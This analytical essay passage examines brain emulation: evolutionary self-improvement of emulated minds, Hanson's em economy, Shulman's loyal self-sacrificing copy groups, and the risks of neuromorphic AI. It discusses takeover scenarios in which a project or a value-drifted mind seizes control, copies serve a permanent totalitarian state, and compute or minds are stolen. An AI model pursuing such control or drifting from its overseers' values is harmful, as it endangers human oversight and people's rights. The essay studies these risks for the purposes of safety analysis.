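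No one is known to have redesigned a brain's architecture, and doing so deliberately would probably require a short theory of intelligence, which may not exist.

### Evolutionary search on emulations

Evolutionary search automates trial and error. A program makes many copies of an emulation, alters each at random, scores them, and makes the next generation from the best, without anyone having to know why those copies scored higher.

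The most direct argument for an intelligence explosion through uploading relies on this method. Emulations that initially understood their own minds no better than people do now would run the search on themselves, selecting for general intelligence. After enough generations, some might be intelligent enough to work out how to improve themselves deliberately, and the explosion would continue from there. A more cautious plan is to stop the search once it has produced minds somewhat more able than any human, and then ask them to design an AI from scratch.

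Testing altered copies over many generations can raise ability far more than testing them all at once. Suppose random alterations change ability by amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 1,000 altered copies then gains about 3.2 points. Ten generations of 100 copies use the same number of trials but gain about 25 points, because each generation starts from the best copy from the one before.

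That result depends on alterations doing no harm on average. If they lower the score by 3 points on average, the best of 100 copies is still half a point worse than its parent, and the search makes no progress. With 1,000 copies, each generation gains about a quarter of a point. The average harm from a random alteration therefore matters more than almost anything else, and nobody has measured it for a human brain.

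Breeding experiments show that selection can change brains quickly. In one, published in 2013, biologists bred some guppies for larger brains relative to their bodies and others for smaller ones. After two generations, the brains of the two lines differed by about 9%, and large-brained females did better at a task that involved telling numbers apart. The large-brained fish also had fewer offspring and smaller guts, though a smaller gut would not matter for an emulation. But the breeders were choosing among genes that had already worked in living fish, whereas random edits to a scanned brain would be untested.

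### Whether the search could keep going

Chalmers doubts that emulation is extendible, but his argument still works if emulation soon leads to another method that is. He counts artificial evolution as extendible because people could improve the algorithm and run it for longer.

Evolutionary search on emulations appears to qualify for the same reason, but running it for longer helps only while small changes can still produce better minds. Chalmers mentions the possibility, which he finds not very plausible, that humans are at a local maximum, where no easy path leads to greater intelligence. A walker on top of a foothill is stuck in the same way, because every step leads down even if there is a mountain nearby.

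He is less optimistic about enhancing biological brains, because he expects their speed and architecture to limit the gains. An emulated brain could run faster, but it would begin with the same architecture. A search that stalled after moderate gains would not produce superintelligence by itself, though it might still contribute to an intelligence explosion if the improved minds could find another method.

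### What evolution left undone

Natural selection has been improving brains for a very long time, so the easy improvements may already have been made. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg developed a test for proposed enhancements that accounts for this possibility. In the later version, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge, anyone who proposes an enhancement should explain why humans have not already evolved it.

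Some improvements may not have evolved because of limits that no longer apply. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. Food was often scarce for our ancestors, and the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head. Neither limit applies to an emulation, though its owner would have to buy more computer chips to run extra neurons. This is the best reason to expect some benefit from larger brains, even though the correlation between brain size and ability is modest.

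Evolution may also have been too slow. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a recessive mutation that improves fitness by 0.1%. Such a mutation takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years for humans, to spread from one in ten thousand of a population to half of it. An emulation project could install a change in every copy on the same day.

In other cases evolution gets stuck. A person might be healthier without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so natural selection may be unable to shrink it away gradually. An engineer can make several changes at once, but has to know which changes belong together. A blind search on emulations would lack that knowledge and get stuck much as evolution does.

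Finally, people may want something that evolution never selected for. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve formal mathematics and literacy, perhaps at the expense of smell or navigation. An emulated mathematician could do without those. But Bostrom and colleagues contrast mathematics and literacy with general learning ability, which natural selection did favour. The challenge therefore leaves most room for specialised improvements, while the argument for an explosion depends on gains in the general ability to do research.

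### Entangled brains and modest tweaks

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson describes an economy run by emulations, or "ems". He assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise them beyond "a limited set of tweaks", because brains remain poorly understood.

In a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as the object code a machine runs, without the source code its programmers wrote. He argued that even with dozens of such programs, it would be very hard to extract a general one that did the same work. His critic, Rafal Smigrodzki, replied that brains organise themselves from a small number of principles. He added that devices with a few hundred electrodes can already bypass large parts of the nervous system and move a limb, which he said suggests that the brain's functions are separable. Hanson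 answered that this one result did not show that the brain is more modular than most software.

Hanson is right that a working connection to one function does not reveal how the others depend on each other. But his analogy is mainly an objection to deliberate redesign. You can test random changes to a program without reading it, although random changes to object code usually break it. Brains break less easily, and some children who have a whole hemisphere surgically removed still learn to walk and talk, and go to school.

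This resilience means that many altered emulations might keep working, so the search could try many alterations, though it doesn't imply that many would be improvements. A brain that compensates for damage may also compensate for small alterations, making their effects too small for a test to detect.

The evidence from drugs and brain size fits Hanson's expectation of modest gains better than it fits an explosion. Modest gains could still be valuable because a project could give them to every emulated scientist at once, but the evidence doesn't suggest that each improvement would make the next one larger.

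### What the tests would measure

With a ten-hour test, a hundred generations at five times normal speed would take about eight days. With a three-year research project as the test, the same hundred generations would take 60 years. Developers in a hurry would therefore prefer short tests, which measure much less of what makes a good scientist.

Selection can exploit this difference. In the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding two lines of rats, one from those that made few errors in a maze and the other from those that made many. By the seventh generation, the two lines' scores hardly overlapped. But in later experiments the low-error line was not consistently better at other tasks, so much of what looked like intelligence was an aptitude for Tryon's maze.

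Short reasoning tests work reasonably well in people because those who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Chalmers notes that correlations found in humans need not hold in artificial systems. An alteration might make an emulation faster at puzzles without improving its scientific judgement, so the test would become less reliable as the search for improvements went on. Restarting each copy from a saved state would prevent it from remembering the questions, but over many generations the search could still favour alterations that suit those particular questions.

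Researchers could reduce the problem by changing the tests often and giving the winners long projects before copying them. This would catch many false gains, but it would also bring back the delay that short tests were supposed to avoid.

### Values under selection

Selecting altered copies of a scientist for intelligence does not preserve the scientist's values. A copy might score higher on a test because it reasons better, or because it has become obsessed with winning and stopped caring about anyone else. If each accepted change moves a mind's values one small step in a random direction, a hundred changes typically leave them only about ten steps from where they began, because many of the steps cancel out. The values end up a hundred steps away if selection always favours the same direction.

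Values could shift even if nobody ran a deliberate search. In *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST*, Hanson (1994) argues that fast, cheap copying might again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values. The emulations that became numerous would tend to value life even when it was hard or short. In *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) adds that selection could favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves.

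The main reply is that an emulation starts with human values, and a careful project might not lose them. It could leave long intervals between generations to give the improved minds time to find ways to reduce further drift. It could also keep the original running to judge the copies. Both precautions would help, but the original might not notice a subtle change in a copy much more intelligent than itself, and a copy whose values had drifted might see nothing wrong with them.

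Who volunteers to be scanned could make this worse. Early scans would probably destroy the brain, so the first people to accept them might be unusually willing to take risks. Among them, those who did not mind creating many damaged copies would be the most likely to run an evolutionary search on themselves.

### Damaged and suffering copies

Nobody knows whether software can suffer, but if emulations can, trial and error could harm a great many minds. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy. According to BioEdge (2026), Sandberg recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly.

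In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom researchers would have a duty to look after. It might be wrong to switch them off, and he was unsure whether researchers could store them while trying to make a better version. The same questions apply to failed alterations. If the project in the earlier example had to keep one copy of each of its 20,000 altered scientists running, at 20,000 H100s each, it would need 400 million H100s, ten times the world's expected supply at the end of 2026. Storing the copies would be far cheaper, so the search might be feasible only if storing them was acceptable.

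Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, explore these harms through an imaginary emulation called Emma. Her makers average the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjust the result by trial and error. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of processing before her thinking is even partly functional, in a state like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million before it is coherent. The numbers are invented and the story is not meant as a prediction, but it illustrates how much experience could accumulate in minds that nobody intended to keep.

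Emma's makers could not plausibly claim they deleted the early versions in self-defence, because those versions were too impaired to threaten anyone. Giving later versions pleasant lives would not make up for the deletions. Bradley and Saad argue that benefiting one person does not cancel a wrong done to another, just as a thief does not repay the victim by giving a stranger a present.

Safeguards would matter a great deal, because whoever controls the computers could erase or alter an emulation at will. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) compares this power to a hidden device that can remotely change a person's moods and intelligence, or kill them. He thinks the ethics of creating such vulnerable minds depends largely on whether institutions can prevent abuse of that power, and he prefers several competing institutions to a single central one.

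An emulated scientist might volunteer to have copies altered. Sandberg considers it an open question whether painful or lethal experiments on emulations are acceptable if a backup will replace them. A copy would remember agreeing to the experiment, but severe damage could leave it unable to ask the researchers to stop.

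## How the scenarios and their risks depend on the brake

Emulations could transform an economy, or keep a dictator in power, without being any more intelligent than the people they copy. The strength of the complexity brake therefore affects which dangers emulation brings more than whether it brings any. The table compares three outcomes, all assuming that copies can do skilled work. The returns ratio, r, exceeds 1 when extra researchers speed up progress by more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it.

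| | Weak brake | Moderate brake | Strong brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One project rapidly improves its own minds | The economy grows very fast, but minds stay close to human level | Many human-level minds make slow progress on theory |
| Assumptions | The first workforce can find a theory of cognition, r stays above 1 for a long time, and the project keeps its methods secret | Copies become much cheaper than human workers, and improvements come in small steps that rivals can imitate | Each discovery takes far more effort than the last, and few changes to a brain help |
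| Signs | Improvements arrive at shorter and shorter intervals on the same hardware, and one project pulls ahead | Wages fall towards the cost of running an emulation, and several projects stay within about a year of one another | The number of researchers grows much faster than their results, and scores on tests of ability level off |
| Dangers | One group, or a mind whose values have drifted, takes control before anyone can stop it | People lose their jobs, states race one another, and competition changes what minds care about | Owners exploit or harm huge numbers of copies, and governments use loyal ones as police and soldiers |

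Copying workers requires no theory of cognition, so a brake that slowed only theory would leave the middle column unchanged. The right-hand column describes a case where the brake also slows engineering, and each emulation still needs a lot of hardware after the early savings. If emulations became cheap anyway, the economy could boom while the science of the mind made almost no progress.

If a project sped up only because it bought more computers, outsiders might wrongly conclude that the brake had failed. In Shulman's model of a project that copies its own engineers, one weak form of feedback makes successive doublings of knowledge take 12, 17 and 24 months. If the project also doubled its hardware after each doubling, they would take 12, 8.5 and 6 months.

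### Growth from copying alone

Robin Hanson has given the fullest account of the middle column. *Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson 2008) describes the race to build the first emulation and what would follow, and his later book *The Age of Em* extends the picture to a whole society.

He argues that growth is limited today because factories can produce machines quickly, but nobody can produce skilled workers quickly. Each additional machine therefore has fewer people to run it and adds less output. A standard textbook formula makes output proportional to K^(1/3) · L^(2/3), where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. An emulated worker is a file and some computer hardware, so factories could produce labour as fast as they produce machines. If the economy could duplicate all its equipment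 and workers in a month, its output would double every month.

The world economy now takes about 15 years to double. Hanson expects an economy of emulations, or ems, to double every few weeks. He bases this figure partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass, and partly on history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged and every 1,000 years when they farmed. Farming thus made growth 250 times as fast, and industry made it another 67 times as fast. Another jump between those sizes would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

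The historical argument rests on only two past transitions, so it can only suggest that such a jump is possible. The argument from factories is better because it describes a mechanism, but mass is a poor measure of how quickly an economy could make computers. Making a chip takes about three months in a modern factory, and building a new factory takes years. Emulated engineers would have to make chip manufacturing much faster before the number of workers could double in weeks.

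Even much slower growth than Hanson's would be extraordinary. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, reports that after two years the em economy would be thousands to perhaps billions of times larger than the human one. If it doubled exactly once a month, the em economy would grow about 17 million-fold in two years.

Hardly any of this depends on making minds more intelligent. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that brains remain poorly understood, and he argues that even running ems faster than humans would not add much to growth. He expects discoveries to matter less than they do now because most growth would come from more hardware and more copies. He also expects research into reorganising minds to have its easy successes first, leaving very hard problems. That is close to the complexity brake, but the economy he describes still grows.

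### Life under competition

Rapid growth would enrich owners of capital but not workers. As long as a copy could earn more than its hardware cost, somebody would have a reason to make another. Hanson expects that once around 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments, wages will fall to within about four times the cost of running an em. If running an em cost $2 an hour, wages would fall to about $8 or less, even for lawyers and programmers. Hanson expects humans to live comfortably off their investments, but many people have none and would depend on governments to tax the new wealth and share it out.

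Most wages would go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experienced. Short-lived copies would do much of the work, each existing for a single task before its owner retired or deleted it. Hanson thinks ems would regard this as forgetting an afternoon rather than as dying. They would not go hungry or fall ill, and he expects most to be glad to exist.

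A critic at Econlib (2016) granted that emulation might work but wrote that Hanson's reasoning "isn't very rigorous". The claim about wages is among the more secure parts of his detailed picture, since it follows from cheap copying in a free market. Hanson acknowledges that strong global regulation of copying could prevent that outcome, though he thinks enforcement would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

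### Why Hanson expects rivals

Hanson doubts that the first successful project would take over the world. A cheap emulation would be worth many trillions of dollars, so he expects dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. He can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thinks the winner's rivals would be using similar methods and be at most about a year behind. News of success would bring them enormous investment, and leaks would help them catch up. The leading country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he expects self-interest to restrain it.

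A year's lead looks less reassuring given his own growth figures, because an economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. The leader would not begin at that rate, since it would first need hardware, customers and approval from regulators. But a lead measured in months means little unless we also know the growth rate. If spies and imitators also worked at the speed of ems, the lead would shrink, though it might not if catching up required building factories or persuading human officials.

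In comments on the posts, Hanson and his critics disagreed about whether a project gains by employing its own emulations. Yudkowsky argued that it would get its researchers at wholesale prices while its rivals paid retail. Hanson replied that this ignores opportunity cost, the income a firm gives up by using something it could sell. If an em costs $20 an hour to run and customers would pay $200, using it in-house costs the firm $200. Hanson's argument is correct when the firm can sell the labour freely. Shulman answered that selling might reveal the technology and end the firm's monopoly. A project that wanted to stay secret would have few outside customers, so the cost of using its own ems would be closer to $20. The dispute is therefore mostly about how long a project could keep its methods secret.

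Shulman also asked whether a million copies running a thousand times faster than humans could fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. With a parallel exponent of 0.5, a million researchers accomplish ten times as much as a field of 10,000. A thousandfold speed-up then makes a month equivalent to about 830 years of that field's work. At five times normal speed, the most Binder expects from current chips, the month is equivalent to about four years. Shulman's question is therefore much harder to answer if very fast minds are possible, though neither figure accounts for experiments that take a fixed time.

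Hanson's own scenario may also end up in the left-hand column. He guesses from the pattern of earlier eras that the age of em might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. He takes a thousand times human speed as typical, so an em could do one or two thousand years of thinking in that time. That could be long enough to overcome even a brake that seems strong when measured in calendar years.

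### Loyal groups of copies

Shulman challenged Hanson's competitive economy more directly in his 2010 paper on "superorganisms", or groups of self-sacrificing copies. These groups would not need to be more intelligent than humans, because their advantage would come from how they used copying and deletion.

A superorganism could run copies of a rested emulation in short shifts and delete each one afterwards. The same method would keep the group loyal. Its leaders could test one saved emulation exhaustively, put copies of it into staged situations, and then use only copies of the version they trusted. Because each copy would run only briefly, experience would have little chance to change its values.

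Most people would object to such an arrangement, but only a few would need to accept it. Some philosophers hold that a person survives as long as their memories and character continue, and a copy has both. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophy faculty leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He also suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times, provided other copies could carry on her projects.

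Competition could then favour these groups. Suppose an emulation costs $20 an hour to run and an ordinary one produces $20 of work in that time. A group that produces 10% more can pay $22 for the same hardware, which is more than the ordinary emulation can afford. If one country banned the practice, another that allowed it might grow faster and become more powerful.

Shulman's most disturbing example is a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that would kill 90% of the attackers. Individuals who wanted to live would not take that risk. A superorganism might, because it could replace its losses by making more copies. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months.

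Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and human organisations both get agents to share values much more on a small scale than on a large one. Teams, for example, are more loyal than nations. Keeping values identical throughout a large system could take a lot of resources, and identical values would not by themselves produce good coordination. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the same gains. An em could even agree to the terms of its life, including when it would end, before anyone created it. He accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would cooperate more easily, which might make organisations somewhat larger than today's, but he saw no reason to expect one the size of the world.

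His best objection is that constant resetting throws away what workers learn. Copies that specialise in different jobs acquire different skills, and there may be no way to merge those skills into one mind. The objection weakens Shulman's case that superorganisms would win in ordinary markets, and is especially damaging for research.

The objection has much less force for guards. Watching a prison camera for an hour or searching a message for signs of dissent requires little memory of the day before. Guards need reliability more than originality, and resetting them provides it easily. Even if superorganisms never dominated the economy, a government could use them for its police and army. Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, partly because rulers could put copies of themselves in positions of trust. His alternative, a system of contracts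 and property rights, needs police and courts to enforce it.

### Power without superintelligence

A rough calculation shows that such a government would need little intelligence. If an emulation's work cost no more than a human professional's, the world's AI chips could run about 400,000 emulations. At five times normal speed, they could watch 2 million people around the clock. Shulman imagined enough hardware to run one loyal copy for each resident, and warned that this could make a totalitarian state permanent.

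He thought the same technique could protect people. Two governments that distrust each other could set up joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides watching for banned weapons or experiments. Each side could then reset the inspectors so that they carried away no military secrets. If such treaties went far enough, they could produce a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world with a single highest authority. It could restrain the competition that might otherwise push emulations to make risky changes to their own minds, but it could also impose bad values on everyone, with nobody left to resist.

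The most heated part of the 2008 debate was about whether self-interest would protect biological humans. Hanson argued that this technology would displace competitors through lower costs, as many others have done, and that wars are rare and becoming rarer. Shulman answered that the usual selfish reasons for sparing a weaker group are that one can trade with it or tax it, and that these disappear when its labour is worth less than its food. Hanson said that such comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", which does not answer the argument. But Shulman's comparison overlooks that people with land, shares and legal rights can be worth trading with even when nobody wants their labour. The danger is greatest if their rights collapse, and a strong brake on the theory of cognition would not protect those rights.

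Emulations would need protection too. Sandberg's concern for their welfare applies in all three columns, but a strong brake could prolong the problem. If nobody could discover how to do the same work without a whole human mind, employers would have to keep using whole emulated minds, even for the dullest and most unpleasant jobs.

### Early emulation and computer security

Eckersley and Sandberg looked for features of emulation that would make it predictably more or less dangerous. They concluded that much probably depends on the order of the preceding research.

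If emulation came early, slower computers would keep the first emulations few and expensive, so employers, lawmakers and the public would have time to adjust as the numbers grew. If the breakthrough came later, there could already be enough spare computing power (a hardware overhang) for the population to reach millions almost at once. Early emulation would therefore make a weak brake less dangerous, because a project with few researchers would take longer to exploit whatever it discovered.

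Their more tentative advice, to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, assumes that a larger initial population is safer, plausibly because it would be more varied. If laboratories had already scanned thousands of people when the first emulation software worked, they could start running many different people at about the same time. If scanning came last, copies of one or two people might fill the available computers, which is how a superorganism would begin.

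These two pieces of advice can conflict. Computers keep improving while scans wait in storage, so the delay that produces variety also makes the arrival more abrupt.

Eckersley and Sandberg's other main finding is that the risks depend on who controls the computers. If owners can reliably decide what runs on their machines, emulations have to earn or be given the hardware they use, and their numbers grow no faster than people allow. If computing time is easy to steal, a group of emulations could spread without paying, and Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between states. The less computing power each emulation needs, the more serious the theft would be. On Binder's figures, someone who broke into a data centre with 100,000 H100s could run between two and ten emulations. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the same break-in would be enough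 for 2,500 to 10,000.

Thieves might also take the minds themselves. Copying an emulation's synapse data over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take one to three days. An alert security team would have time to notice, but a thief could finish over a long weekend. Hanson expects most ems to fear such theft, since the thief could enslave or torture the copy or extract its secrets.

Whether open research is wise also depends on computer security. If computers are secure, publishing the methods lets many groups keep pace, so no one gains a decisive advantage from secrecy. If computers are deeply insecure, publishing gives the software to people who can hijack the hardware to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg found some reasons to believe that computers could be made secure, and tentatively favoured open research.

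Hanson relies on leaks to prevent a single winner, and they do make it less likely that one project will end up in control. From this point of view, though, they are also part of the danger, because if secrets escape easily, nobody can be sure where copies of a given mind are running.

### Neuromorphic AI as a by-product

Work towards emulation could produce neuromorphic AI first. Such AI borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without copying a particular brain, so it might have much of a human's ability to learn without a human's values. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised this concern in 2012, and in 2026 it became the main premise of an argument that emulation research does more harm than good.

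According to this argument, a finished emulation could be very valuable, because it would begin with the character of a real person, but research would reach it by small steps. A project halfway there might have an accurate model of a neuron, a rule for how connections change over hours, or a working patch of cortex, and AI developers could adopt any of these. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems makes the world more dangerous, and only the last few per cent bring the benefit. Suppose success scores 10 points and a stalled project scores minus 2. The research is worth doing only if its chance of success is better than one in six. These numbers are invented, but emulation is so difficult that a project's chance of success could easily be below such a threshold.

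Missing data make the problem worse. If scientists cannot measure how some part of the brain changes, engineers may train an artificial network to fill the gap. It is easier to find a network that works than one that works as a human brain does. The resulting emulation could behave like a person for half a minute and then gradually diverge as it learned differently from a person. Keeping the research secret until the emulation was complete would prevent the leak, but this is unlikely because the project would involve too many people and instruments over too many years.

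The risk depends partly on how much understanding of the brain an emulation needs. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, asks whether the first emulation will mostly copy low-level parts, as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, or rely heavily on advanced cognitive neuroscience, as the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth expects. Hayworth's route would give AI developers more neuroscience to borrow.

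A weak brake also makes neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive before emulation, because researchers working towards emulation could find a compact algorithm that anyone could use. If the brake is strong, a mind is made of interdependent details, and a fragment of one would not do much by itself.

In reply to the 2026 case, a defender of brain mapping argued that a complete wiring map would reveal little new about the cortex, which tens of thousands of papers already describe, but would be far more useful for the older regions behind innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Researchers characterise about ten a year, and at that rate 3,000 groups would take three centuries. A map could show which groups to study first, and knowing how the brain produces compassion might help engineers give AI better motives. The 2026 case's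 author gave this exception some weight for projects that only map the brain, but not for those that aim at a full emulation.

Another reply was that complete data need not lead to understanding, and language models are an example. This is a fair point about theory, but someone could copy a simulated mouse cortex, enlarge it and train it without knowing why it learns. Nobody has shown that this would work, and a piece of cortex separated from the rest of the brain might learn very little.

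Commenters also doubted that AI companies need the help, since their systems are improving quickly without it. The reply was that people want emulations because a human mind can still do things that AI cannot. If so, any successful project must at some point put those abilities into a computer, where others might copy them. If AI already has the abilities, there is less reason to build the emulation. This is a good argument, but it shows only that there would be abilities to copy. Developers might find them too expensive to use or too entangled with the rest of the brain. Even the case's main proponent thought that little had passed from neuroscience to AI so far.

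Some organisations are looking for the brain's methods on purpose. The company Flourish has reportedly received $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists has said the company wants data to help discover the brain's core algorithm. Stopping emulation projects would not stop this kind of work. The arguments for early emulation are also hard to reconcile with the fear that emulation research will reveal the brain's methods as a by-product, because hurrying the research would hurry those discoveries too.

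### If AI does the research first

Hanson's account in *The Age of Em* depends on emulation arriving while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities. As of late 2026, that order looks unlikely, because AI systems already write software and do some research, while nobody has emulated a mouse brain.

All three outcomes remain possible if AI comes first. Hanson's growth argument applies to any worker that a factory can produce, so it covers AI systems as well as emulations, except in jobs that need a body. One developer's systems could still improve themselves rapidly if the brake is weak, and a strong brake could still leave the world with many capable artificial minds and no explanation of how they think.

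An emulation inherits a person's values, for better or worse, while an AI system gets its values from training, and developers cannot yet verify the result. Loyal groups of copies would also be easier to create with AI systems, because developers routinely start every copy of a model from the same saved state, stop it when the task ends, and do not need a volunteer who accepts deletion. However, if the saved state has a hidden flaw, every copy has it. Hanson's objection also applies to AI systems, since one that restarts from the same state every time loses what it learned unless it leaves notes.

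Emulations might then arrive in a world that had little economic use for them. On Binder's figures, even a thousandfold cut in the cost of emulation would only match the cost of a current AI model, and AI would probably have become cheaper in the meantime. People might still want to be emulated to live longer, but few emulations could support themselves by working. Their safety would depend on laws and on whoever controlled the AI. By then there could also be an enormous stock of computers, so the slow introduction Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for would no longer be possible.

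AI researchers could also take over the third step of the argument by looking for a theory of cognition without waiting for an emulated workforce. They would have to study the same brain through the same slow experiments. If they found the theory, emulated scientists would no longer be needed to discover it. If millions of capable AI researchers spent years on the problem and made little progress, that would be better evidence for a strong brake than anything available now. It would still not be conclusive, because the AI researchers might lack some judgement that good human scientists have. An emulation project could test this by having emulated scientists work on the same problem.
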